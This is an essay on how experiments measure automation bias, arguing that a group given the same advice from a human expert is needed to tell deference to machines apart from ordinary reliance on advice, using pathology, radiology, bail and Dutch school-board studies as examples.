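# Separating automation bias from ordinary trust in advice: the human-advice control group in experiments on AI

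## What automation bias is and how experiments test for it

Automation bias is deferring too much to an automated system instead of checking its output and weighing other information. The idea comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, and researchers now apply it to people who work with AI in medicine, hiring and public administration. Their experiments often show people following wrong advice from a machine. Testing whether people follow it *because* it comes from a machine takes a different experiment.

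In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, the same experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, an expert who had been right alone saw a wrong AI estimate and ended up on the wrong side of 25%. Such errors can harm patients, because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells may come back falsely negative and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

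If another pathologist had looked at the image and wrongly said "about 40%", some of the 38 answers would probably still have changed. The experiment didn't test advice from a colleague, so nobody knows how many.

The AI's advice was also fairly good. It led experts to correct 29 wrong answers, and with its help their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. Following advice that usually helps is not obviously foolish, even if doing so goes wrong in 38 cases.

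### The definition and its two kinds of error

Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. They described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later papers still quote this wording, including *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of biased hiring software. People who rely on this shortcut can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the pathologists did. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, which happens mostly in monitoring work.

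The definition contrasts relying on automation with looking carefully at all the available information. It does not mention a human adviser, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

Mosier and Skitka's own experiments follow the same pattern. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which students watched gauges and a map while a computerised aid told them when to press which button. The experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. On average, the students obeyed 3.9 of these six instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen.

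Skitka points out that commission errors are logically possible only when there is an aid to follow. A student working alone may press the wrong button, but not on an aid's instructions, so the count of 3.9 has no direct counterpart in a group without an aid. The natural comparison would be a group that gets the same wrong instructions from another person.

Skitka did ask how far the results were due to automation alone. In a follow-up, 70 students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated engine 2. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students followed whichever source was stated to be more reliable. She took this as a sign that the students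 in the earlier flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw. The follow-up helps explain how commission errors happen, but it shows little about whether people defer more to machines than to other people, because it compared the computer with an instrument panel.

### The basic advice experiment

Most current experiments on AI advice use a set-up that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. It has three steps:

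1. The participant makes a first judgement alone.
2. The participant sees the advice.
3. The participant makes a final judgement, and is free to keep the first one or change it.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with a wrong AI would have made the same mistake alone. Experiments that show the advice together with the task can't measure a change of mind.

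If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each scored as right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. In the pathology case, the first answer is right but the advice and the final answer are wrong. Some scoring schemes also count it as over-reliance when all three are wrong, although the person may never have changed their answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the pathology experiment, uses the narrower count to exclude other biases.

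Their headline rate of 7% is the 38 errors divided by all 560 aided estimates. But many of those estimates could not have produced this error, because the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. The chance that an expert who is right gives way when the AI is wrong must therefore be higher than 7%.

For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

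weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they move away from the advice and greater than 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

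For yes-or-no tasks, the usual measure is the switching rate, the share of decisions in which people change their answer after seeing the advice. In the pathology experiment, experts moved 67 of 560 estimates (12%) across the 25% line to the AI's side. Some researchers calculate the rate using only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed, which gives a higher figure for the same behaviour.

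Two people can give advice the same weight even though only one of them switches. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% crossed the threshold, but one who starts at 5%, sees 25% and settles on 15% gives the advice the same weight without switching. Neither weight nor switching takes the correct answer into account, and a weight of 0.5 is a good policy only if the adviser is sound. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

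They also cite a finding that, in practice, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Their own experts moved about half the way towards the AI's estimate, and they suggest that people may take advice from algorithms more readily than from humans. This inference is weak because the 30% comes from other people doing other tasks with other advisers, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Their average of 0.51 also comes from a modified formula that ignores direction, so a move away from the AI still counts as reliance on it. A separate analysis that keeps the direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. That is still above 0.3, but the two figures still come from different experiments.

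Algorithm appreciation means relying more on an algorithm than on a human who gives comparable advice, and algorithm aversion means relying on the algorithm less. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) treat algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias. The two are opposites if they mean trusting a machine too little and too much, but not if aversion is defined by comparison with a human. Suppose doctors accept 30% of an AI's wrong suggestions and 50% of a colleague's. They show algorithm aversion, but they may well also show automation bias as it was defined in the 1990s.

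### Control groups and what they stand in for

A causal claim is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, because the same doctor can't meet the same patient for the first time twice, once with a suggestion and once without. Experiments estimate it with a control group of similar people who do the same task without the thing under study.

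Doctors can give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without deferring to it. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when doctors saw a wrong diagnosis suggested by the AI, they gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran hidden in the background, their answer still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), presumably because some cases lead doctors and software to the same mistake. The gap of about 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the study leaves open whether showing the suggestion did any harm.

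The doctors with the hidden AI were an unaided control group, meaning they did the task without advice. A human-advice control group gets equivalent advice that the researchers present as coming from a human. Researchers use the unaided group to estimate what people would have done without advice, and the human-advice group to estimate what they would have done if the advice had come from a person.

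Internal validity is the degree to which a study's design supports its claim about what caused the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with strong internal validity. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This design gives good support to the claim that wrong suggestions lower accuracy, but much less to the claim that they do so because the source is an AI.

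One reason is credibility, meaning how competent and trustworthy a participant thinks an adviser is. In the mammography experiment, the researchers deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would look reliable. Then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A senior radiologist who had been right ten times in a row would also have gained some credibility.

### Why the cause matters in practice

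If people defer to a wrong AI because of something particular to machines, such as a belief that software is objective and consistent, then warnings about AI and training in how it fails address the cause. But if they would defer to any adviser who seemed competent, that training would miss the cause, and people who took it might still accept the same wrong answer from a colleague. It would make more sense to give people more time to check, or to require them to commit to their own answer before they see anyone else's.

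The EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls "automation bias". This wording includes no comparison with how much the same people would rely on a human. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure is part of that context. In the pathology experiment, the ten-second limit raised the weight people gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48, but people in a hurry might well rely more on a colleague too.

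The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats automation bias as an established problem that persists with new AI tools. One of its main examples is an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Extra effort would presumably discourage people from correcting a human's suggestions too, while the effect of liking AI sounds specific to machines. The remedies in the report include teaching AI literacy, which is specific to machines, and getting people to think slowly and deliberately, which should help against bad advice from anyone.

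Training reduced errors in another of Skitka's laboratory flight experiments. Students who had learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. People who have just heard that an adviser misleads its users will probably check it more closely whether it is a computer or a co-pilot, so the effect of the training doesn't show that the problem was specific to machines.

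## What a comparison with unaided judgement leaves open

A doctor might diagnose a patient alone, after a colleague suggests a wrong diagnosis, or after an AI system suggests the same wrong diagnosis. Y(none), Y(human) and Y(AI) denote the outcomes in these three cases, where Y is 1 if the doctor gets the diagnosis wrong and 0 if the doctor gets it right. Researchers can observe only one of the three outcomes for each doctor and patient, but if they randomly assign doctors to three groups, one for each case, the error rate in each group estimates the average of the corresponding outcome.

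The harm from the AI's wrong suggestion is Y(AI) − Y(none). Adding Y(human) and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it splits the harm into two parts:

Y(AI) − Y(none) = [Y(human) − Y(none)] + [Y(AI) − Y(human)]

The first bracket is the advice effect, the change that comes from getting this advice from a person. The rest is the source effect, the further change when the same advice comes from an AI. An experiment with only an AI group and an unaided group measures only the sum of the two effects.

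Suppose doctors working alone get 20% of a set of cases wrong. They get 50% wrong after wrong advice from a human, and 55% wrong after the same advice from an AI. The AI's advice raises the error rate by 35 points, and a study whose only control group is unaided doctors could easily report all 35 as automation bias. But the human's advice raises the error rate by 30 points, so the source effect is only 5 points.

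The same 20% and 55% would fit other splits equally well. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows are also invented:

| Errors alone | Errors after wrong human advice | Errors after wrong AI advice | Total effect | Advice effect | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 55% | 35 points | 0 points | 35 points |
| 20% | 50% | 55% | 35 points | 30 points | 5 points |
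| 20% | 65% | 55% | 35 points | 45 points | −10 points |

In the top row, doctors ignore their colleagues' advice and follow the AI's. In the bottom row, they show algorithm aversion, following the AI less than their colleagues, yet its bad advice still lowers their performance by 35 points. Only the second column distinguishes these situations.

Opposite effects can also partly cancel out in an average. A source effect of 5 percentage points might mean that 5% of decisions go wrong only when the adviser is an AI, or that 15% go wrong only with an AI and another 10% only with a human.

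Some experiments include a group that receives human advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes a survey experiment that compares advice from a human analyst, advice from an AI algorithm and no advice. Experiments on Dutch school-board decisions also include a human adviser. The experiments below have no human-advice group, and some have no unaided group either.

### Experiments that compare AI advice with no advice

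Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured the total effect. They showed 169 psychology students 60 images of made-up tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. The students had to say whether each patient had a fictitious disease, and the right answer depended only on which colour was more common. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each image, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 images and wrong for the ten that had one particular 40/60 mix of colours.

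Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten images, compared with 0.69 for students without it. Students were randomly assigned to the groups, and both groups saw the same images, so the difference of about 1.5 errors is a good estimate of Y(AI) − Y(none). It is unknown how many of those errors would have occurred if the labels had come from an experienced pathologist.

Two online experiments, with about 200 people each, added a later stage without the AI. In the first, people with the AI got 35% of the misleading images wrong, compared with 6% in the unaided group. After the AI was gone, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5%. In the second, people who had the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% afterwards, a drop that was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute call these lasting errors inheriting the AI's bias, and suggest that people may have learned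 a new classification rule from the AI's labels. People whose teacher had mislabelled the same images might well have learned the same wrong rule, so even the lasting errors need not be due to anything about machines.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The false marks misled the inexperienced readers, but those readers might have found a senior colleague's mark just as hard to dismiss, or harder.

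In the pathology experiment, the experts served as their own unaided control, but none of them estimated the images a second time without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day might estimate 28% two weeks later without any advice. If the true figure was below 25% and the AI's estimate was above it, Rosbach and colleagues would count that change among the 38 correct judgements that the AI overturned. They chose this task partly because pathologists often disagree about it, which makes some changes like this likely. A second unaided reading would have shown how many of the 38 changes to expect without the AI.

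The same gap affects their estimate that experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. The researchers used a regression that predicts each expert's final estimate from two things, the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × (first estimate) + 0.44 × (AI's estimate) + an adjustment for the expert + error

The expert and the AI look at the same tissue. Where the AI was fairly accurate, the experts' second estimates would probably have been related to its estimate even if they had never seen it, because both depend on the true percentage. The regression could then have given the AI some weight even though its advice had no effect, so 0.44 may overstate how far the advice moved people. Rosbach and colleagues warn that such regressions are harder to interpret when the judge and the adviser share information.

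### Experiments in which everyone gets AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), accuracy fell from 80% when the AI's suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so this fall is not the difference between working alone and working with a bad AI.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
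|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

Some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may come from correct suggestions helping them. If they would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), correct suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions caused nearly all of the gap. The suggestions clearly had a large influence, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse a wrong suggestion is than none.

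A randomised trial with physicians has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group received unaltered recommendations.

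Physicians in the group with planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning quality, compared with 84.9% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, including three without planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, the unadjusted gap in the other three was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

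The trial gives good evidence that wrong recommendations lead to worse diagnoses than right ones, even among physicians with this training. Its abstract also concludes that the errors did this "by inducing automation bias", which is reasonable if the term means any harmful reliance on an automated system. But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, and none that read the same recommendations attributed to a human consultant. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis could mislead a physician whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a consultant.

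The annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has neither an unaided control group nor a human-advice one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented each one with the words "according to the AI". They randomly assigned participants to different versions of this task. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, some saw three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three right ones, and some could win a bonus for accuracy. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include a baseline group without suggestions.

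Without a baseline, a missed error is hard to interpret. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rules could easily choose the wrong figure without advice from an AI.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, has the same problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

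In the annotation experiment, even the link between liking AI and missing its errors may not be specific to machines, because the researchers measured attitudes and could not assign them at random. People who like AI may be more trusting in general, or less inclined to check anybody's work. Showing some participants the same figures "according to an analyst" would help test this. If liking AI predicted missed errors only when the figures were attributed to AI, the evidence that the link is specific to machines would be much stronger.

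### Other explanations for the same errors

Anchoring could account for part of the effect in the pathology experiment. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to it, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that this happens even when the number is irrelevant. A pathologist who sees "40%" may drift towards it without having any opinion about the AI. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias. But "40%" from a colleague is an anchor too, so in a comparison with human advice, most of this pull would count as part of the advice effect.

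Anchoring may not explain everything in the data. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was further from the truth than the expert's own, whereas a pure anchor should have about the same influence whether or not it is accurate. The experts may have noticed poor advice. The difference could also be another effect of the missing second reading, because a poor estimate is less closely related to the tissue the expert is looking at.

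Experimenters also give their AI systems credibility, often on purpose. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions for this reason. Vicente and Matute kept misleading images out of the first ten trials of their first experiment to maintain some trust in the AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time. To keep a single bad recommendation from destroying participants' trust, they added that the AI might occasionally miss images that look easy to people.

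Early performance does not always matter, though. In the annotation experiment, people treated the last seven suggestions much the same whether the first three had all been right or all wrong, perhaps because three were too few to make a difference.

Credibility is harder to assign than anchoring because it can contribute to either effect. If people follow the AI because the experimenter says it is 85% accurate, they would presumably follow a human described the same way, so this is part of the advice effect. If they already assume that software counts cells better than people do, that adds to the source effect. An unaided group has no adviser to believe in, so it can't help separate the two.

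Following advice also saves effort, whoever gives it. In the annotation experiment, having to type in a replacement made participants miss more errors but also reject fewer correct suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it).

Lack of motivation may be a large part of this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did had online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. The pattern fits this explanation, but experts also know more, which makes errors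 easier to spot. And when Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus, accuracy did not improve, although the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%.

Finally, participants may do what they think the experimenter wants, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. If a researcher puts an AI's answer above every image, people may reasonably conclude that they are supposed to use it. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many still relied on it, as they might if they were going along with the experimenter. This is a weaker explanation for the errors that continued after the AI was turned off, because participants no longer had any advice to follow.

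Participants given human advice would face much the same pressure to use what the experimenter provides, so comparing them with the AI group removes most of the problem. Some of it remains because participants who guess that the study is about trust in AI may behave differently when they see the AI label.

### When an unaided control is the right one

A hospital deciding whether to install a diagnostic tool wants to know the total effect, which is whether its doctors will make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if a human adviser would have caused the same error. For this decision, comparing doctors with and without the tool is the right design, and a human-advice group would add cost without changing the answer.

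The total effect must include the cases where the tool is right, however. In the invented example, wrong AI advice raised the error rate from 20% to 55%. Suppose that right advice lowers it from 20% to 10%, and that the tool is wrong in a share p of cases. The overall change in the error rate, in percentage points, is then:

35p − 10(1 − p) = 45p − 10

The tool reduces users' errors if it is wrong in less than about 22% of cases. If it is wrong in 5%, their error rate falls by almost 8 percentage points. If it is wrong in 30%, like the AI in the main part of the mammography experiment, their error rate rises by 3.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that 30% is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. A test set with many wrong suggestions is useful for studying how people respond to them, but it is little help in deciding whether a hospital should buy the tool.

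Some randomised trials address the hospital's question directly. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the 50 physicians worked through complex cases and had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital could conclude that giving doctors access to a strong model may not be enough to improve their diagnoses, regardless of their attitudes to machines.

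The same reasoning applies to remedies. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a nudge intended to reduce uncritical acceptance of a model's output among 72 physicians with AI training. If such a nudge reduces errors with the tool a hospital uses, the hospital has good reason to adopt the nudge, even if it would work equally well against bad advice from people.

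But the alternative to an AI can be a second doctor. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, the control group got standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and *Augmentation or erosion* puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%. These results can help a screening programme choose between the two procedures. They don't show whether radiologists defer more to an AI than to each other, because the procedures differ in much more than who gives the advice.

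## Adding a group advised by a human expert: the Dutch school-board experiments

In parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can consult an algorithm's risk score. Several experiments have tested how such scores change people's judgements. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc object that these experiments compared the algorithm's advice only with no advice. To show that people defer to an algorithm because it is an algorithm, they argue, researchers should compare its score with an equivalent numeric score from a human expert.

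Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add a second requirement, that participants have evidence contradicting the score, so that they have to choose which to believe. The researchers then ran three experiments in the Netherlands that meet both requirements.

### What the court experiments compared

One of the studies they criticise is by Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*. It covers 554 online workers, who estimated how likely defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if released. Each worker read short profiles of 25 people, drawn from a set of 500 real cases. One group also saw a sentence giving an algorithm's risk score. The control group saw the same profiles without that sentence. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated how far the score had pulled people towards it:

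influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

This works like the weight of advice, except that the control group's average replaces a person's own first estimate. Suppose workers who don't see the algorithm's estimate put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the algorithm's estimate is 60%, and workers who see it average 50%. The influence is 0.5. But if a probation officer's estimate of 60% would also have brought the average to 50%, none of that influence is due to the source being an algorithm.

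*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, another 2019 paper by Green and Chen, drew the same criticism. So did *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019). They showed laypeople 50 cases from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After answering, participants saw a computer program's prediction, were told it was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. The program's advice had a small effect, mostly toward predicting no further crime.

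The study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had no human adviser, even though they took their hypotheses from research on advice between people. They expected participants to move towards the program's prediction "if the findings on human advice carry over to machine advice". But they also cite an earlier experiment in which advice presented as human had a much larger effect than "statistical" advice.

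Green and Chen wanted to know how risk scores change predictions, and a group without the score is the right control for that question. The criticism applies when someone reads the results as evidence that people defer more to machines than to human advisers.

Evidence from real judges has the same limitation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that if someone a judge releases is later arrested for a violent crime, the mistake does less damage to the judge's reputation when the algorithm had recommended leniency. A lenient recommendation from an official panel of human experts could protect judges in the same way, and comparing cases with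 and without the algorithm's recommendation can't rule that out.

### Why the other evidence has to disagree

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as over-reliance on algorithmic advice "even in the face of 'warning signals' from other sources". Participants in *Disparate Interactions* had few such signals. The profiles they saw listed the five facts that the algorithm used, such as age and number of prior arrests, plus the defendant's race and gender. Nothing in the profiles suggested that the algorithm's figure was wrong. A participant who moved towards that figure because they had no idea how to turn the facts into a percentage may have been making good use of a better estimate than their own.

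Agreement with the score is more informative when a second source contradicts it, because participants can't follow both and their choice shows which one they gave more weight. Skitka's flight task also had this feature, since the gauges contradicted the aid's wrong instructions. The Dutch experiments add a second group that gets the same contradicted advice from a human expert.

### Study 1: three teachers and one contract

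The first study had 605 participants. It went as follows:

1. Participants read about a school board that had to end the contract of one of three teachers.
2. They saw a score from 1 to 10 for each teacher. One group read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other group read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.
3. They also saw a personnel evaluation, which disagreed with the scores about who should go.
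4. They chose a teacher. Participants who picked the one that the scores pointed to counted as following the advice.

In the algorithm group, 11.5% followed the advice, compared with 11.9% in the consultant group. The source effect was therefore −0.4 percentage points, slightly in the direction of algorithm aversion but far too small to be meaningful.

The study expresses this comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of following the advice are the share who followed it divided by the share who didn't, which gives 0.115 / 0.885 = 0.130 for the algorithm and 0.119 / 0.881 = 0.135 for the consultants. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.58. A ratio of 1 would mean the two advisers had the same influence, and a ratio above 1 would indicate automation bias as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define it.

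About one participant in nine sided with an algorithm against a personnel evaluation, and about as many sided with human consultants. Without the consultant group, it would have been natural to call the first result automation bias.

### Study 2: advice that fits a stereotype

The second study, with 904 participants, repeated this comparison and again found no significant difference between the algorithm and the human experts. It also varied the ethnic background of the teacher who received the low score to test selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice when it matches a stereotype and disregarding it when it doesn't.

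Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly. This is worrying for governments that hope algorithms will make decisions more neutral, because even a fair algorithm can lead to biased decisions if officials follow its advice only when it suits their prejudices. But here too, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the algorithm and the human consultants, so participants seem to have used the consultants' scores just as selectively.

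Study 2 suggests that a human expert's score might well produce a racial pattern similar to the one in *Disparate Interactions*, where the algorithm's score was 25.9% more effective at getting workers to raise their risk estimates when the defendant was black. Green and Chen called such patterns "disparate interactions", but their only adviser was an algorithm, so their experiment could not show whether a human adviser would produce them too.

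Another possible reading of study 2 is that some participants were inclined to end the minority teacher's contract regardless of the scores. When that teacher had the low score, these participants would have counted as following the advice, although they were acting only on prejudice. A group that saw the teachers and the personnel evaluation but no scores would have shown how many people chose the minority teacher anyway. The result is evidence of discrimination under either reading, but only the first reading is about how people use advice.

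Advice can also match professional intuition rather than a stereotype. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The study concludes that officers don't trust AI blindly and can use their discretion to correct its mistakes, but also that a fair AI system is unlikely to correct the biases of officers who follow it only when they already agree. All of the recommendations came from an AI, so we don't know whether the officers would have been as selective with advice from a colleague, though Study 2 gives some reason to think they would.

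### Study 3: civil servants after the benefits scandal

For the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants, who are more like the people who would use such scores at work. The study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The authority had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

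The civil servants showed no sign of deferring more to the algorithm than to human experts, as in the first two studies. They also showed no selective adherence, unlike the participants in study 2. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

This is plausible, but the third study differed from the second both in surveying civil servants and in taking place after the scandal. Officials may have been less prone to selective adherence all along, perhaps because their jobs had taught them to justify decisions about people. They may also have been quicker to guess the purpose of a study about a minority teacher and an algorithm, especially that year, and answered accordingly. Separating these explanations would require data from civil servants surveyed before the scandal or members of the public surveyed after it.

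The scandal also makes the main comparison harder to interpret. It showed very publicly what can go wrong when officials rely on an algorithm, so it may have lowered their trust in algorithms more than their trust in consultants. If officials had previously deferred more to algorithms than to human experts, the scandal could have removed that difference before the study. Study 3 is good evidence about Dutch civil servants at that time, but weaker evidence about what they would have done a few years earlier or what officials would do in a country without such a scandal.

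### How large a difference the studies could have missed

A non-significant difference does not show that the algorithm and the consultants have the same influence. Study 1's interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 1.58. If 11.9% of people follow the consultants, that means between 7.3% and 17.6% follow the algorithm. So study 1 is compatible with a substantial algorithm aversion, and also with people being almost 50% more likely to follow bad advice when it comes from an algorithm. Showing that the two advisers have nearly the same influence would take an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole interval lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

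The interval is this wide partly because only about 12% of participants followed the human advice, while the power calculation for study 1 had assumed 30%. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and a given odds ratio is much harder to detect when so few people follow the advice. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, using a one-sided test at the 5% level (looking only for extra deference to the algorithm).

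| Share following human advice | Share following the algorithm if the odds ratio is 1.5 | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 9 points | about 330 |
| 12% | 17% | 5 points | about 610 |

Study 1 had about 300 people per group, which would have been nearly enough under the original assumption. At the rate that actually occurred, it had only about a 54% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5.

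The later studies were larger, which considerably strengthens Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's case. Suppose each study divided its participants equally between the two advisers, and about 12% of those advised by human experts followed the advice in each study. Then study 2 had an almost 70% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, and study 3 had a chance of over 80%. If the true ratio were 1.5 in all three studies, the chance that none would detect it would be only about 2%. A ratio of 1.25, which would mean 14.6% following the algorithm and 12% following the experts, would go undetected in all three about a third of the time. On these assumptions, the three null results together are fairly strong evidence against a large source effect in this task, but weak evidence against a small one.

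A small source effect could still matter to a government that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If 2.6% of decisions made with bad advice went wrong only because the advice came from software, that would affect 2,600 people in every 100,000 such cases.

### What happens when hardly anyone follows the advice

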